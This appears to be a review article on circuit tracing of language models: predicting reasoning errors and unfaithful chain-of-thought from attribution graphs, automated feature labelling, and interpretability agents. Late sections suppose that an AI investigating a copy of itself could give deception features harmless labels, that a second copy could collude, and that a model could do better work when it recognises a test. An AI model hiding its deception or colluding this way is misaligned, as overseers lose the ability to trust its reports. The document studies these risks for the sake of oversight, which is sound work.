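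The merged graph for one trace records only whether a dependency exists, not how strong it is. Its nodes are tokens at particular layers instead of labelled features, so it can show which numbers fed into the 14 but not what the model did with them. Dai and colleagues also combined graphs from many traces and found that the tokens with the most inputs included spaces, full stops and "the". These tokens may matter to how the model organises text, and the researchers report that disturbing structurally important nodes changes its reasoning. But the pattern is little help in judging whether a particular step is sound.

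Tracing one sample took between half an hour and three hours on an H200 processor, for models of at most 8 billion parameters. At an average of 90 minutes, a thousand samples would take about two months.

### Predicting errors from graph statistics

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) presents circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). The method reduces each graph to a list of statistics and trains a classifier on them to predict whether the step was correct, so no one has to read the graphs.

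Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions, and the school maths problems of GSM8K. The graphs come from a replacement model with per-layer transcoders. By default, each graph starts at the last token of the step and has up to 4,096 feature nodes.

A larger Llama model labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the two artificial tasks, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded all steps after the first mistake in a trace, because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong number. Errors occurred in 0.2% of steps for true-or-false expressions, 1.2% for arithmetic and 6.6% for GSM8K.

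CRV's statistics fall into three groups. The first describes the whole graph, including the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The second covers how active and influential the nodes are, and the third covers how they are connected, such as the density of connections and the length of paths.

The researchers compared CRV with measures of the model's confidence, with methods that follow its internal activity from layer to layer, and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on that activity. Each score below is the percent chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

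| Method | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV trained on true-or-false | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

When the training and test problems were of the same kind, CRV did better than every alternative on all three tasks. Nobody had to label features, form supernodes or propose a mechanism. The datasets contain about 290,000 steps, so analyzing their graphs by hand would take at least 290,000 hours at an hour per graph. The classifier can succeed even if the graphs misdescribe the model's mechanism, as long as they differ reliably between right and wrong steps, so its success is no evidence that the graphs are accurate.

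CRV's signal is still too weak for practical checking. A threshold that catches 95% of arithmetic errors also flags 37% of correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, 120 would be wrong, and CRV would catch 114 of them but also wrongly flag about 3,700 correct steps. On GSM8K it would flag 80% of correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific tool because it takes far more computation than the methods it outperforms.

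CRV also transfers poorly between tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic does worse on GSM8K than a simple confidence measure, and the one trained on true-or-false expressions does worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways, but each classifier might instead have learned what a hard step looks like in its own task.

### Reasoning or difficulty

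A model makes more mistakes on hard steps, so a classifier could predict errors well by detecting difficulty alone. Such a classifier would have no information about what went wrong in a given step.

Zhao and colleagues report results separately for arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators. CRV still performs best at each level, so it does more than distinguish long problems from short ones. But steps within one problem also differ in difficulty. Adding 5 and 9 is much easier than multiplying −9 by 54, even if both are steps in the same seven-operator problem.

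Another of their experiments bears on the question more directly. They took the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question:

| Task | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 68.7 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| GSM8K | 70.3 | 70.2 |

On GSM8K, the earlier graph did as well as the later one. On arithmetic, the later graph scored about 42 points above chance and the earlier one about 36. The earlier graph may contain the beginnings of a mistake, for instance if the model is already preparing the wrong operation, or it may only reflect that a hard step is coming. The 6.5-point gain on arithmetic suggests that the later graph contains something about the step itself, but GSM8K shows no such gain.

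The later graph explains the model's next-token prediction at the end of the step. It shows the calculation only to the extent that the calculation affects that prediction, so it isn't a direct record of the calculation either.

The pattern of connections also contributes little. Removing the statistics that describe it lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those on node activity and influence lowered it to 88.3. A classifier might therefore do nearly as well from the transcoder features alone, without any tracing.

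The probes in the comparison were too weak to be a good test of whether the graphs add anything to the model activity that researchers build them from. The probes used activity averaged over the whole step and scored 54 on arithmetic, barely above chance. On the other two tasks, they worked best on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

The best evidence against the difficulty explanation comes from two interventions. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 14 but then multiplied it by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used its statistics to find a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In another problem, amplifying a multiplication feature corrected −42 to −41.

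A measure of difficulty wouldn't have identified a particular feature. But a person still had to interpret the feature and decide how to change it. Suppressing multiplication might also have prevented the first error regardless of its cause, and two selected successes don't show how often such repairs work.

A better control would have the model write the same step many times from the same preceding text. Some attempts would be right and others wrong, but the difficulty would be the same. A graph from before the step would be identical for every attempt, so a classifier could not use it to separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. If the classifier could separate them using the later graph, it would be detecting something specific to the attempt. That might just be a wrong number already written in the text, so researchers would also need to compare the classifier with one that reads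 only the text.

It would also help to train a classifier on only the operation, the size of the numbers and the step's position in the trace. If this simple classifier scored close to 92.5 on arithmetic, most of CRV's signal would probably reflect how difficult the step is.

### Comparing a graph with the written sentence

A correct step can still be unfaithful, for example when a model reaches an answer first and then writes a sound argument for it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* looks for a mismatch between each sentence and its graph. Its method, CIE-Scorer, also uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

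To save computation, CIE-Scorer traces only a few tokens per sentence. It first drops tokens about which the model had little uncertainty. For each remaining token, it puts a different token in that place, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and scores how much the change matters:

$$N = \lambda D_{sentence} + (1-\lambda) D_{later}$$

$D_{sentence}$ is the change in the sentence's meaning, $D_{later}$ is the change in what the model predicts next, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The graph includes tokens whose scores are high after an upward adjustment for uncertainty. The program traces back from the last of these tokens and keeps only the features on them.

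A second network compresses each sentence's graph into a short list of numbers. For the written side, the method averages the model's internal activity over the sentence at one middle layer and converts the result to the same format. It then builds a network of sentences for each side, linking each sentence to the next and to later ones with similar content. The final score is the distance between these two networks, based on differences in both their sentences and their links.

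The distance comes from training on traces that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. For each trace, the training minimises

$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\, m-s)$$

where $s$ is the distance, $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful trace and 0 for a faithful one, and $m$ is the smallest distance wanted for unfaithful traces. Training therefore pulls the two sides together for faithful traces and pushes them apart for the rest. A large distance means that a trace resembles those labelled unfaithful, so it isn't an independent measurement of a mismatch.

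These are the accuracies on four sets of questions, compared with those of CRV and of a language model that judged the written reasoning against detailed criteria:

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| Biomedicine | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

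CIE-Scorer was the most accurate method on every set, and it traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV. The figures need some caution because another table in the paper swaps the algebra and biomedicine results, and the text gives a gain of 5.4 points on algebra where this table gives 3.3 over the best alternative. A detector trained on biomedicine had a slightly higher F1 score on the logic questions than one trained on logic, but most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the original score.

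It is doubtful that the graphs are responsible for these results. The written side is also made up of the model's internal activity, so a classifier trained on it alone might do well. The researchers removed several parts of the method one at a time but don't report a version without any graph.

The compressed graphs also leave out the kind of evidence that was crucial in the Haiku case, where a path ran from the user's suggested answer in the prompt to the false intermediate value. CIE-Scorer's graphs keep only features within the current sentence, so they have no node for such a hint and could reflect it only through its effects on those features.

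The labels are another limitation because annotators assigned them from visible signs in the written reasoning, such as steps that appeared to justify an answer chosen in advance. A detector that reproduces these labels may find only what a careful reader would. The labels can't test whether it works on traces that look fine to a reader, where graphs would be most useful.

Researchers can add a hint to a prompt and check whether it changes the answer, which gives labels that depend less on how the trace reads. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint-based tests overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. A trace that doesn't mention a hint may still describe other steps the model took.

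Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested a much simpler detector. They trained probes on the residual stream to find cases where a model switched to a hinted answer and then wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. The probes could predict this before the model had written any reasoning, and they worked in cases that were hard to recognise from the text. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also used linear probes, and found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they start to reason.

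Graph-based detectors should therefore be routinely compared with a probe of this kind on the same traces and labels. If the probe did as well from a single position before the trace begins, flagging a suspicious answer would not require tracing every sentence. A graph could still help explain a flagged answer, as it did when Haiku divided the user's 4 by 5.

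## Using language models to read and investigate circuits

To explain a flagged answer with a graph, someone has to label the features, group them into supernodes, form a hypothesis about the mechanism and test it with interventions. Language models can now do the labelling and grouping for a few cents, and researchers have begun to try them on forming and testing hypotheses.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found people better than language models at both reading and investigating circuits. But people make mistakes too. The team labeled one feature "sum ends in 5", when it responds more specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Every sum that activates the feature does end in 5, so its strongest examples fit the wrong label as well as the right one. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99, 1,000 end in 5, and the feature should be active on at most 200 of them.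 The mistake is visible only in the other 800, where the feature is inactive.

A language model that reads the same examples is likely to make the same mistake. How much to trust an automatic label therefore depends on which cases researchers tested it on.

### Running features on new prompts

Researchers can get more informative examples by writing them. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) run a graph's features on a few extra prompts designed to distinguish between possible roles. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 2.5 million features.

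A language model first lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts with similar wording. For the Dallas prompt, these included "A state in the United States is Texas". The language model has no further part in the process. A program measures each feature on each probe, and fixed rules give the feature one of four roles:

- If its activity peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, it is a detector for that word.
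- If it sits in layer 7 or later and peaks on words like "is" or "the", it promotes a nearby content word as output, as in "say Austin".
- If it is active across much of a probe without a clear peak, it stands for a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features count as concept features, which respond to several related words.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The probes help interpret one feature in layer 20. It is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it might simply detect that word. In the probes it is also active on "as" and "the", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so under the rules its name is "say capital".

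Gemma's graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the rules put 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published human version of the graph groups only 21. If everything outside the groups counts as error, the automatic version has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version. The higher scores are weak evidence that the labels are good, because 458 features will usually cover more of a graph than 21, regardless of their labels.

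Birardi and Paulo tested the labels with a swap like the one that made Haiku answer "Sacramento". They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified the groups for another, and counted a success if the first token of the new state's capital appeared in Gemma's continuation. They let attention patterns change during the swap, although the graphs freeze them. One control used the same number of random features from the same layers, and another used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels.

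| Question | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The large gap between the labelled groups and both controls is good evidence that the labels identify features connected with the named state, book or company. The automatic groups also worked about as well as human ones. With Texas as the target, they redirected the answer for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for human groups. The human groups covered only the Texas side of that comparison, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

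However, the percentages in the table are best cases. For each pair of states, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, and searched for a better strength if a swap failed. With all three groups and the preset strength, about 31% of the capital swaps and about 6% of the book swaps worked.

A swap can also succeed without two-step reasoning. If someone amplifies features named "say Austin" and the model writes "Austin", this confirms the name but doesn't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The closest match to the Haiku experiment is a swap that changes only the state groups, which worked for 24% of pairs at the preset strength.

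Some failures exposed wrong labels. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified the feature groups labeled as the company and expected its founder's name, Palmer Luckey. Gemma instead produced "Rift", the company's headset. They suspect that the features in these groups represented the product. The label alone would not have revealed this, and the error would not have affected the graph's scores.

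In three of the four domains, intervening on random features as a control weakened the original answer even more than intervening on the labelled groups did, but it rarely produced the target answer. A weaker right answer after suppressing a group is therefore weak evidence for the group's label. A change to a particular new answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

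With fixed rules, anyone can check why a feature got its name. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few circuits and didn't measure how much the results depend on them. The rules also failed on a French prompt because their list of words like "is" and "the" was in English. All four kinds of question are short and ask for a fact that the model can find in two steps.

### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

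The ADAG pipeline, by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by what activates them and what they do to the answer. For a neuron with activity $m$, the program computes two lists of numbers on each prompt:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in the prompt, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of candidate answer $j$. The first list shows how much each token contributed to the neuron's activity, however far back the token was. The second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate's logit.

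Two neurons belong together if they are alike on both lists. If $s_{in}$ and $s_{out}$ are the cosine similarities of their input and output lists, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

$$\frac{2\, s_{in}\, s_{out}}{s_{in} + s_{out}}$$

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with $s_{in} = 0.9$, but have different effects, with $s_{out} = 0.1$. An ordinary average would give 0.5, while this formula gives 0.18. If one neuron raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, $s_{out}$ may be negative, in which case the combined similarity is zero. The program averages these values over many prompts and divides the neurons into clusters. With simpler clustering methods, 10% to 23% of the neuron pairs within clusters had opposite effects on every candidate, compared with 0.1% or less with this formula. The researchers still have to choose the number of clusters by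 hand, and they used 64 for state capitals.

One language model then reads the prompts with the influential tokens highlighted and describes what each cluster responds to. Another describes which answers the cluster promotes or suppresses. To score a description, another model reads it with the prompts, without highlighting, and predicts the numbers in the lists. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring of several descriptions, and another model shortens it to a label.

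On eight groups from the earlier manual study of the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions scored 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the language models' scored 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison is biased towards the language models, because they had 20 attempts at each description and the best was chosen using the same score. The scoring also used prompts that the describers had already read, so a description could score well and still fail on a new kind of prompt.

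Interventions gave a more independent check. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made Llama answer "Texas". Both results fit the labels. Switching off most other clusters individually had little effect.

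The wording of the labels is less dependable. One cluster is labeled "small state names" in one of the paper's tables and "Delaware Wyoming" in another. The description of what another cluster responds to begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader".

A more ambitious test examined a circuit that nobody had worked out. In the prompt, an impatient user with five pills left over from breakfast asks which to take next, and Llama sometimes advises taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced more than 150 variants of this prompt, divided the neurons into 20 clusters, and sampled 50 replies after removing or doubling each cluster. With the clusters unchanged, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice.

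| Label of the cluster | Harmful replies with the cluster removed | Harmful replies with it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the first cluster's neurons made harmful advice more common, which fits its label as a cluster that steers the model towards safe advice about pills. The second cluster responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, and the experiment showed how much that word matters. The pipeline made these useful discoveries about a real weakness without a person reading any graph.

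But the last two labels were misleading about what the clusters do. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster should have made the model less safe; instead, the harmful replies disappeared. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" cluster doubled them. Both labels fit the pattern across the prompt variants, where a larger contribution from the "safety" cluster went with fewer harmful replies, so they were consistent with everything the describing models had been given.

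Arithmetic was harder for ADAG. The researchers traced all 10,000 sums up to 99 + 99 and formed 256 clusters. For 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the answer from 42. Small effects gave some support to a few labels. Removing "correct even operand sums", for example, raised the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%. But the same circuit contains a cluster labelled "first operand 86", although neither number in the sum is 86.

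### Handing the descriptions to a language model

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, having GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, do both the labelling and the grouping. They also used Gemma-2-2B, this time with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the others in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. At each stage of the grouping, it also receives the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers.

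Annotating a graph with a language model costs about 5 cents if the graph has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has 585. Annotating the 2,000 graphs for a long reasoning trace would therefore cost between $100 and $1,200, whereas a researcher would need 2,000 to 4,000 hours. The quality of the annotations now matters much more than their price.

The team used two quizzes to compare the quality of GPT-5 mini's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one, a language model reads a description of a group and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In the other, it has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group.

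| Groups made by | Average features per group | Finding the member feature | Finding the right passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random choice of features | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini does better than people on the first quiz, but the quiz favors its method. The model groups features by their descriptions, and the quiz tests whether the descriptions in a group are alike. People sometimes group features for other reasons, as with the feature for central Texas landmarks in Haiku's "say Austin" group, and a sensible group like that would lose marks. On the second quiz, which uses the passages themselves, people and GPT-5 mini are about equal.

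The quizzes would also miss the mistake about sums ending in 5. Their wrong options come from unrelated features in the same graph, so a passage containing 36 + 59 might appear next to one about rivers, and "sum ends in 5" would be enough to identify the right passage. The quizzes would catch the error only if the wrong options included sums like 32 + 43, which end in 5 but don't activate the feature.

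The team then wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the missing step and half with a country. In 97 of the 100 graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group named after the right place. It missed the place's features in two of the others, and the last graph had none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

This is a strong result for a method that needs so few resources, but GPT-5 mini could have inferred Texas from its training and its input, which included the question and the likely answers. Its instructions required it to take names only from the feature descriptions, not from the prompt. It didn't invent a group in the one graph that had no features for the missing place, but a single case is weak evidence. The instructions also required it to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, and the experiment then tested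 for those steps.

A simple control would be to give GPT-5 mini the Dallas question with feature descriptions from an unrelated graph. If a "Texas" group still appeared, the name would have come from GPT-5 mini's general knowledge. The interventions help to rule this out, but the drop after suppression is weak evidence because Patel and colleagues don't report a comparison with random groups. The rise after doubling is better evidence, because a random disturbance is more likely to harm a correct answer than to improve it.

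Success on these questions shows that a language model can recognise a step that the researchers already expected and for which the transcoder has well-named features. The scoring also depends on knowing the answer, because a program searched the labels for the place's name, and an unfamiliar mechanism would have no name to search for.

The addition results suggest that groups may score well on the quizzes without describing a mechanism. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 sums. They already knew the general mechanism from Haiku, which combines an exact calculation of the last digit with an estimate of the total. Of the 1,885 groups that GPT-5 mini made, only 12 had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named after digits or symbols in the prompt, and another 29% after numbers as output. Yet groups from 20 of these graphs scored 87% and 70% on the two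 quizzes. A group of features for the digit 4, for example, is coherent and accurately named but doesn't explain how the model adds.

Part of the difficulty is probably that GPT-5 mini receives the list of feature descriptions without the graph, so it lacks each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. A person reading a graph for addition can see that two features for the inputs feed a third that promotes the final digit, and work out the third feature's role from its place in the circuit.

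The results also depend on the choice of units. When the team ran the same pipeline on neurons instead of transcoder features, GPT-5 mini could place only 22% of the neurons in a group, compared with 60% of the features. In one question about Vermont, only the transcoder version had a group for the state.

### Searching many graphs for surprises

Annotating a graph costs 5 cents, so researchers can annotate graphs without knowing in advance which are worth reading. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5 mini annotate their graphs, and had a larger model, GPT-5.4, rate each graph on scales such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. They used the ratings to choose ten graphs for people to review, and found two interesting.

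In one example, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups of features for rivers and streams, though the sentence doesn't mention water, and when Gemma continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features might reflect that association without any plan for the following words. A next test would be to suppress those features and check whether "River" still appears later.

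The other sentence was about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best". Gemma completed it with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, which suggests that Gemma processed them in parallel.

Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the search doesn't show how many interesting ones the judge missed. If people read a random sample of 100 rejected graphs and found nothing interesting, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rejected graphs were interesting, so the judge could still have missed up to about 30. Wrongly rejected graphs hardly matter in a survey of curiosities, but they are the main concern in a search for deception.

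### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent is a language model that can take actions such as running code, read the results and decide what to do next. It can therefore try to form and test hypotheses, which an annotation pipeline leaves to people. Birardi and Paulo suggest that an agent with a limited number of experiments could use each result to choose its next probe. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies agents that explain how the components of a circuit work together on a task. It notes that programs increasingly find circuits on their own, but explaining those circuits still largely takes human analysis.

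The natural way to evaluate such an agent is to have it repeat a published analysis and compare its explanation with the original. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) did this with two systems built on Claude Opus 4.1 and found the comparison hard to trust. Claude had probably read about the best-known circuits during training, including the one GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude didn't mention during its analysis that it recognised this task, so the problem would have been easy to miss without a separate test of its memory.

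Even when Claude showed no sign of knowing the published result, it could often guess something close to it. Researchers have described a fairly small set of roles for the parts of a circuit, and the task suggests which roles a model would need. For instance, a circuit for naming the right person probably has a part that finds the names and a part that copies one of them. An agent can propose both parts without running an experiment, and it would still get full marks if it were graded only by comparing its final explanation with the published one.

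The same comparison can penalize careful work. An agent that remembers the published account and writes it down scores higher than one that runs good experiments supporting a slightly different account, even though only the second agent has investigated the model.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) examines how agents reach their conclusions. Its system, MechEvalAgent, runs the code from an agent's project and checks, among other things, whether the results support the claims in the write-up. This check is useful because language models can write a fluent, plausible account of an experiment regardless of the results. The paper includes ten tasks based on documented circuits and others on questions that nobody had specifically studied.

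For the documented circuits, the prompt gives the agent the hypothesis and suggests methods, so these tasks test whether an agent can carry out an analysis, which is easier than coming up with the explanation. On the open questions, agents have to come up with both the hypothesis and the method. There is no published answer for them to remember, but also none to compare their findings with, and checking that the conclusions match the results doesn't show that the experiment was good. For example, an agent might correctly report that suppressing its circuit weakened the model's answer, when suppressing random features would have done the same.

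Agents also make it easier to find an intervention whose result matches a hypothesis by luck, because an agent can try hundreds of combinations of layers, features and strengths overnight. If each combination had a 5% chance of matching a false hypothesis, an agent that tried 20 independent combinations would have a 64% chance of finding at least one match.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps show this happening with features that had no relevant label. In their questions about company founders, random features redirected the answer in 1.5% of pairs at first and in 7.6% after a search over strengths. They also ran the search on their controls, so readers can see how much of the success rate it might explain. Readers could not judge this if an agent reported only its best setting.

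### Features that only an AI can interpret

Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential even if researchers completely solve the problem of taking a network apart. Someone would still have to translate the resulting formal description into words people understand, and it would be far too long to translate by hand. On this view, language models would do the translating, and the goal would still be an explanation a person can follow.

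A more radical proposal would drop that goal for individual features. Features are hard to label largely because of the limits of human readers. Many neurons in later layers depend on words far back in the text, and a person who sees only a short passage around the peak activation may never find the pattern. An AI could compare thousands of long passages and learn exactly when the neuron is active, even if no short phrase captured the rule. Insisting on short names may also push annotators towards labels like "digit 4", which are easy to understand but explain little. If an AI can predict what a feature will do on a new prompt, its explanation is useful even if nobody can put it into words.

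One objection is that people would lose their simplest check. Anyone can read ten passages about Texas and see that the label "Texas" is reasonable. If a feature has no human description, people would have to trust the AI, which could be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The pills experiment produced two misleading labels, but they were in plain English, so a reader could at least notice that the results contradicted them.

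The investigating model might also be dishonest. A model searching a copy of itself for signs of deception could give the relevant features harmless labels if it had reasons to hide the deception. A second copy might confirm those labels for the same reasons, or because it shares the first one's blind spots.

Using a different company's model as the judge can help check whether a model is favouring its own work. Patel and colleagues repeated their quizzes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, and GPT-5 mini's groups still scored higher than the human ones on identifying member features. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 mini was just favouring its own groups. But even if a whole panel of judges agreed that the groups for addition were coherent, the groups would be no more informative about how Gemma adds.

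The more reliable checks compare the AI's claims with the behaviour of the model under study. In a held-out intervention, the AI first commits to an explanation, and researchers then choose features and prompts it hasn't seen. The AI predicts how changing those features will affect the output, and a program makes the changes and records what happens. The result doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, as long as the AI can't influence the choice of tests or the program that runs them. The check also works for features without names, because the AI only has to predict the effect on the output.

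Those predictions need to be specific and made before the experiment. Predicting only that the answer will change is nearly worthless, since changing random features often does that too. A prediction that setting particular features to twice their normal value in layers 10 to 14 will make "Sacramento" the top answer is a real test of the explanation, because it could easily fail. Researchers would have to count every prediction, including the failures, and run the same changes on random features.

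Researchers would also need to know how well the AI could predict the effects of interventions without the graph. Suppose it predicts 85 of 100 correctly with the graph, and 80 with only the prompt, the answer and a list of the features' names. The graph then adds only five correct predictions. An AI with wide general knowledge could score well on questions about state capitals without learning anything from the circuit, so this comparison matters more as AIs improve.

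Planted mechanisms prevent the AI from relying on memorised answers. Researchers train a model to contain a mechanism that they have recorded but never published, such as a rule that changes the model's answer when a certain name appears, and ask the AI to find it. They should include models with nothing planted, to see how often the AI reports a planted mechanism that isn't there. The main weakness is that a planted rule may be simpler and easier to find than the mechanisms that emerge in ordinary training. A dishonest AI might also recognise the test and do better work on it than in real investigations.

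Researchers who plant a mechanism in a model can tell when an AI leaves it out of its account. Held-out interventions and advance predictions test only the claims that the AI makes, so it could pass both checks by accurately describing nine harmless mechanisms while omitting a tenth that is dangerous. However, planting lets researchers measure omissions only for the kinds of mechanism they know how to plant.

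## Whether long reasoning needs circuit-level explanation

Circuit tracing takes less effort when automated, but researchers disagree about how much of it they need. Some want to extend the method until it works on long reasoning. Others expect to answer most practical questions sooner with simpler methods. A few doubt that anyone can explain such complex systems through their mechanisms.

### The case for extending circuit tracing

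Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave wrong assumptions in place for a long time, whereas a proper debugger exposes many of them at once. Gao thinks understanding helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may only be pretending to share its developers' goals. He also expects understanding to carry over better than behavioural tests to future models that work differently.

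Gao describes circuit tracing as an approach that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. He would rather start with small models, with a fully interpretable GPT-1 as an early target. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

One commenter on the essay calls full understanding unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Another commenter adds that optimising a model against a simple detector rewards the model for evading it. A fuller explanation might be harder to evade.

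Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses more confidence that engineers can build frontier systems people understand, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim.

The joint 2025 report on replicating circuit tracing falls between the two sides, partly because its authors come from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lindsey and colleagues value attribution graphs as a way to find mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. They ask whether graphs could cover thousands or even hundreds of thousands of tokens, and whether such graphs would depend on a few positions or on many. But they list other ways to form hypotheses that take less effort, such as reading chains of thought in bulk and running many probes automatically. They leave open which practical uses need the precision of a graph.

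### When simpler methods work better

The best-known evidence for simpler methods comes from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed worse on a practical task than linear probes, which learn from labelled examples.

The task was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts with a jailbreak attached. Smith and colleagues trained detectors on the activity of Gemma 2 9B across about 4,000 prompts. They tested the detectors on prompts that came from other sources and had unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but asked only for something harmless, such as putting a dangerous request into capital letters.

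The linear probe was nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks, while detectors with several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on new ones. The researchers had expected detectors with only a few SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks, since they have less room to learn accidental patterns. The SAE features did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently.

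The team cut back its SAE research and also doubted transcoders, saying that such methods were unlikely to be "a gamechanger any time soon". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs on tasks where SAEs had at first seemed promising, including finding accidental patterns in data.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. As with transcoders, good reconstruction did not guarantee that the SAEs had found the right units.

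Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind team that even a perfect SAE might have lost to the probe. The comparison favoured the probe because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had thousands of labelled examples. Marks expects interpretability to help most where nobody can collect such examples. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. When the two agree, its answers are the same, so researchers can't use those cases to train a probe to tell which it is doing. Another researcher doubted that this would often be a problem if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

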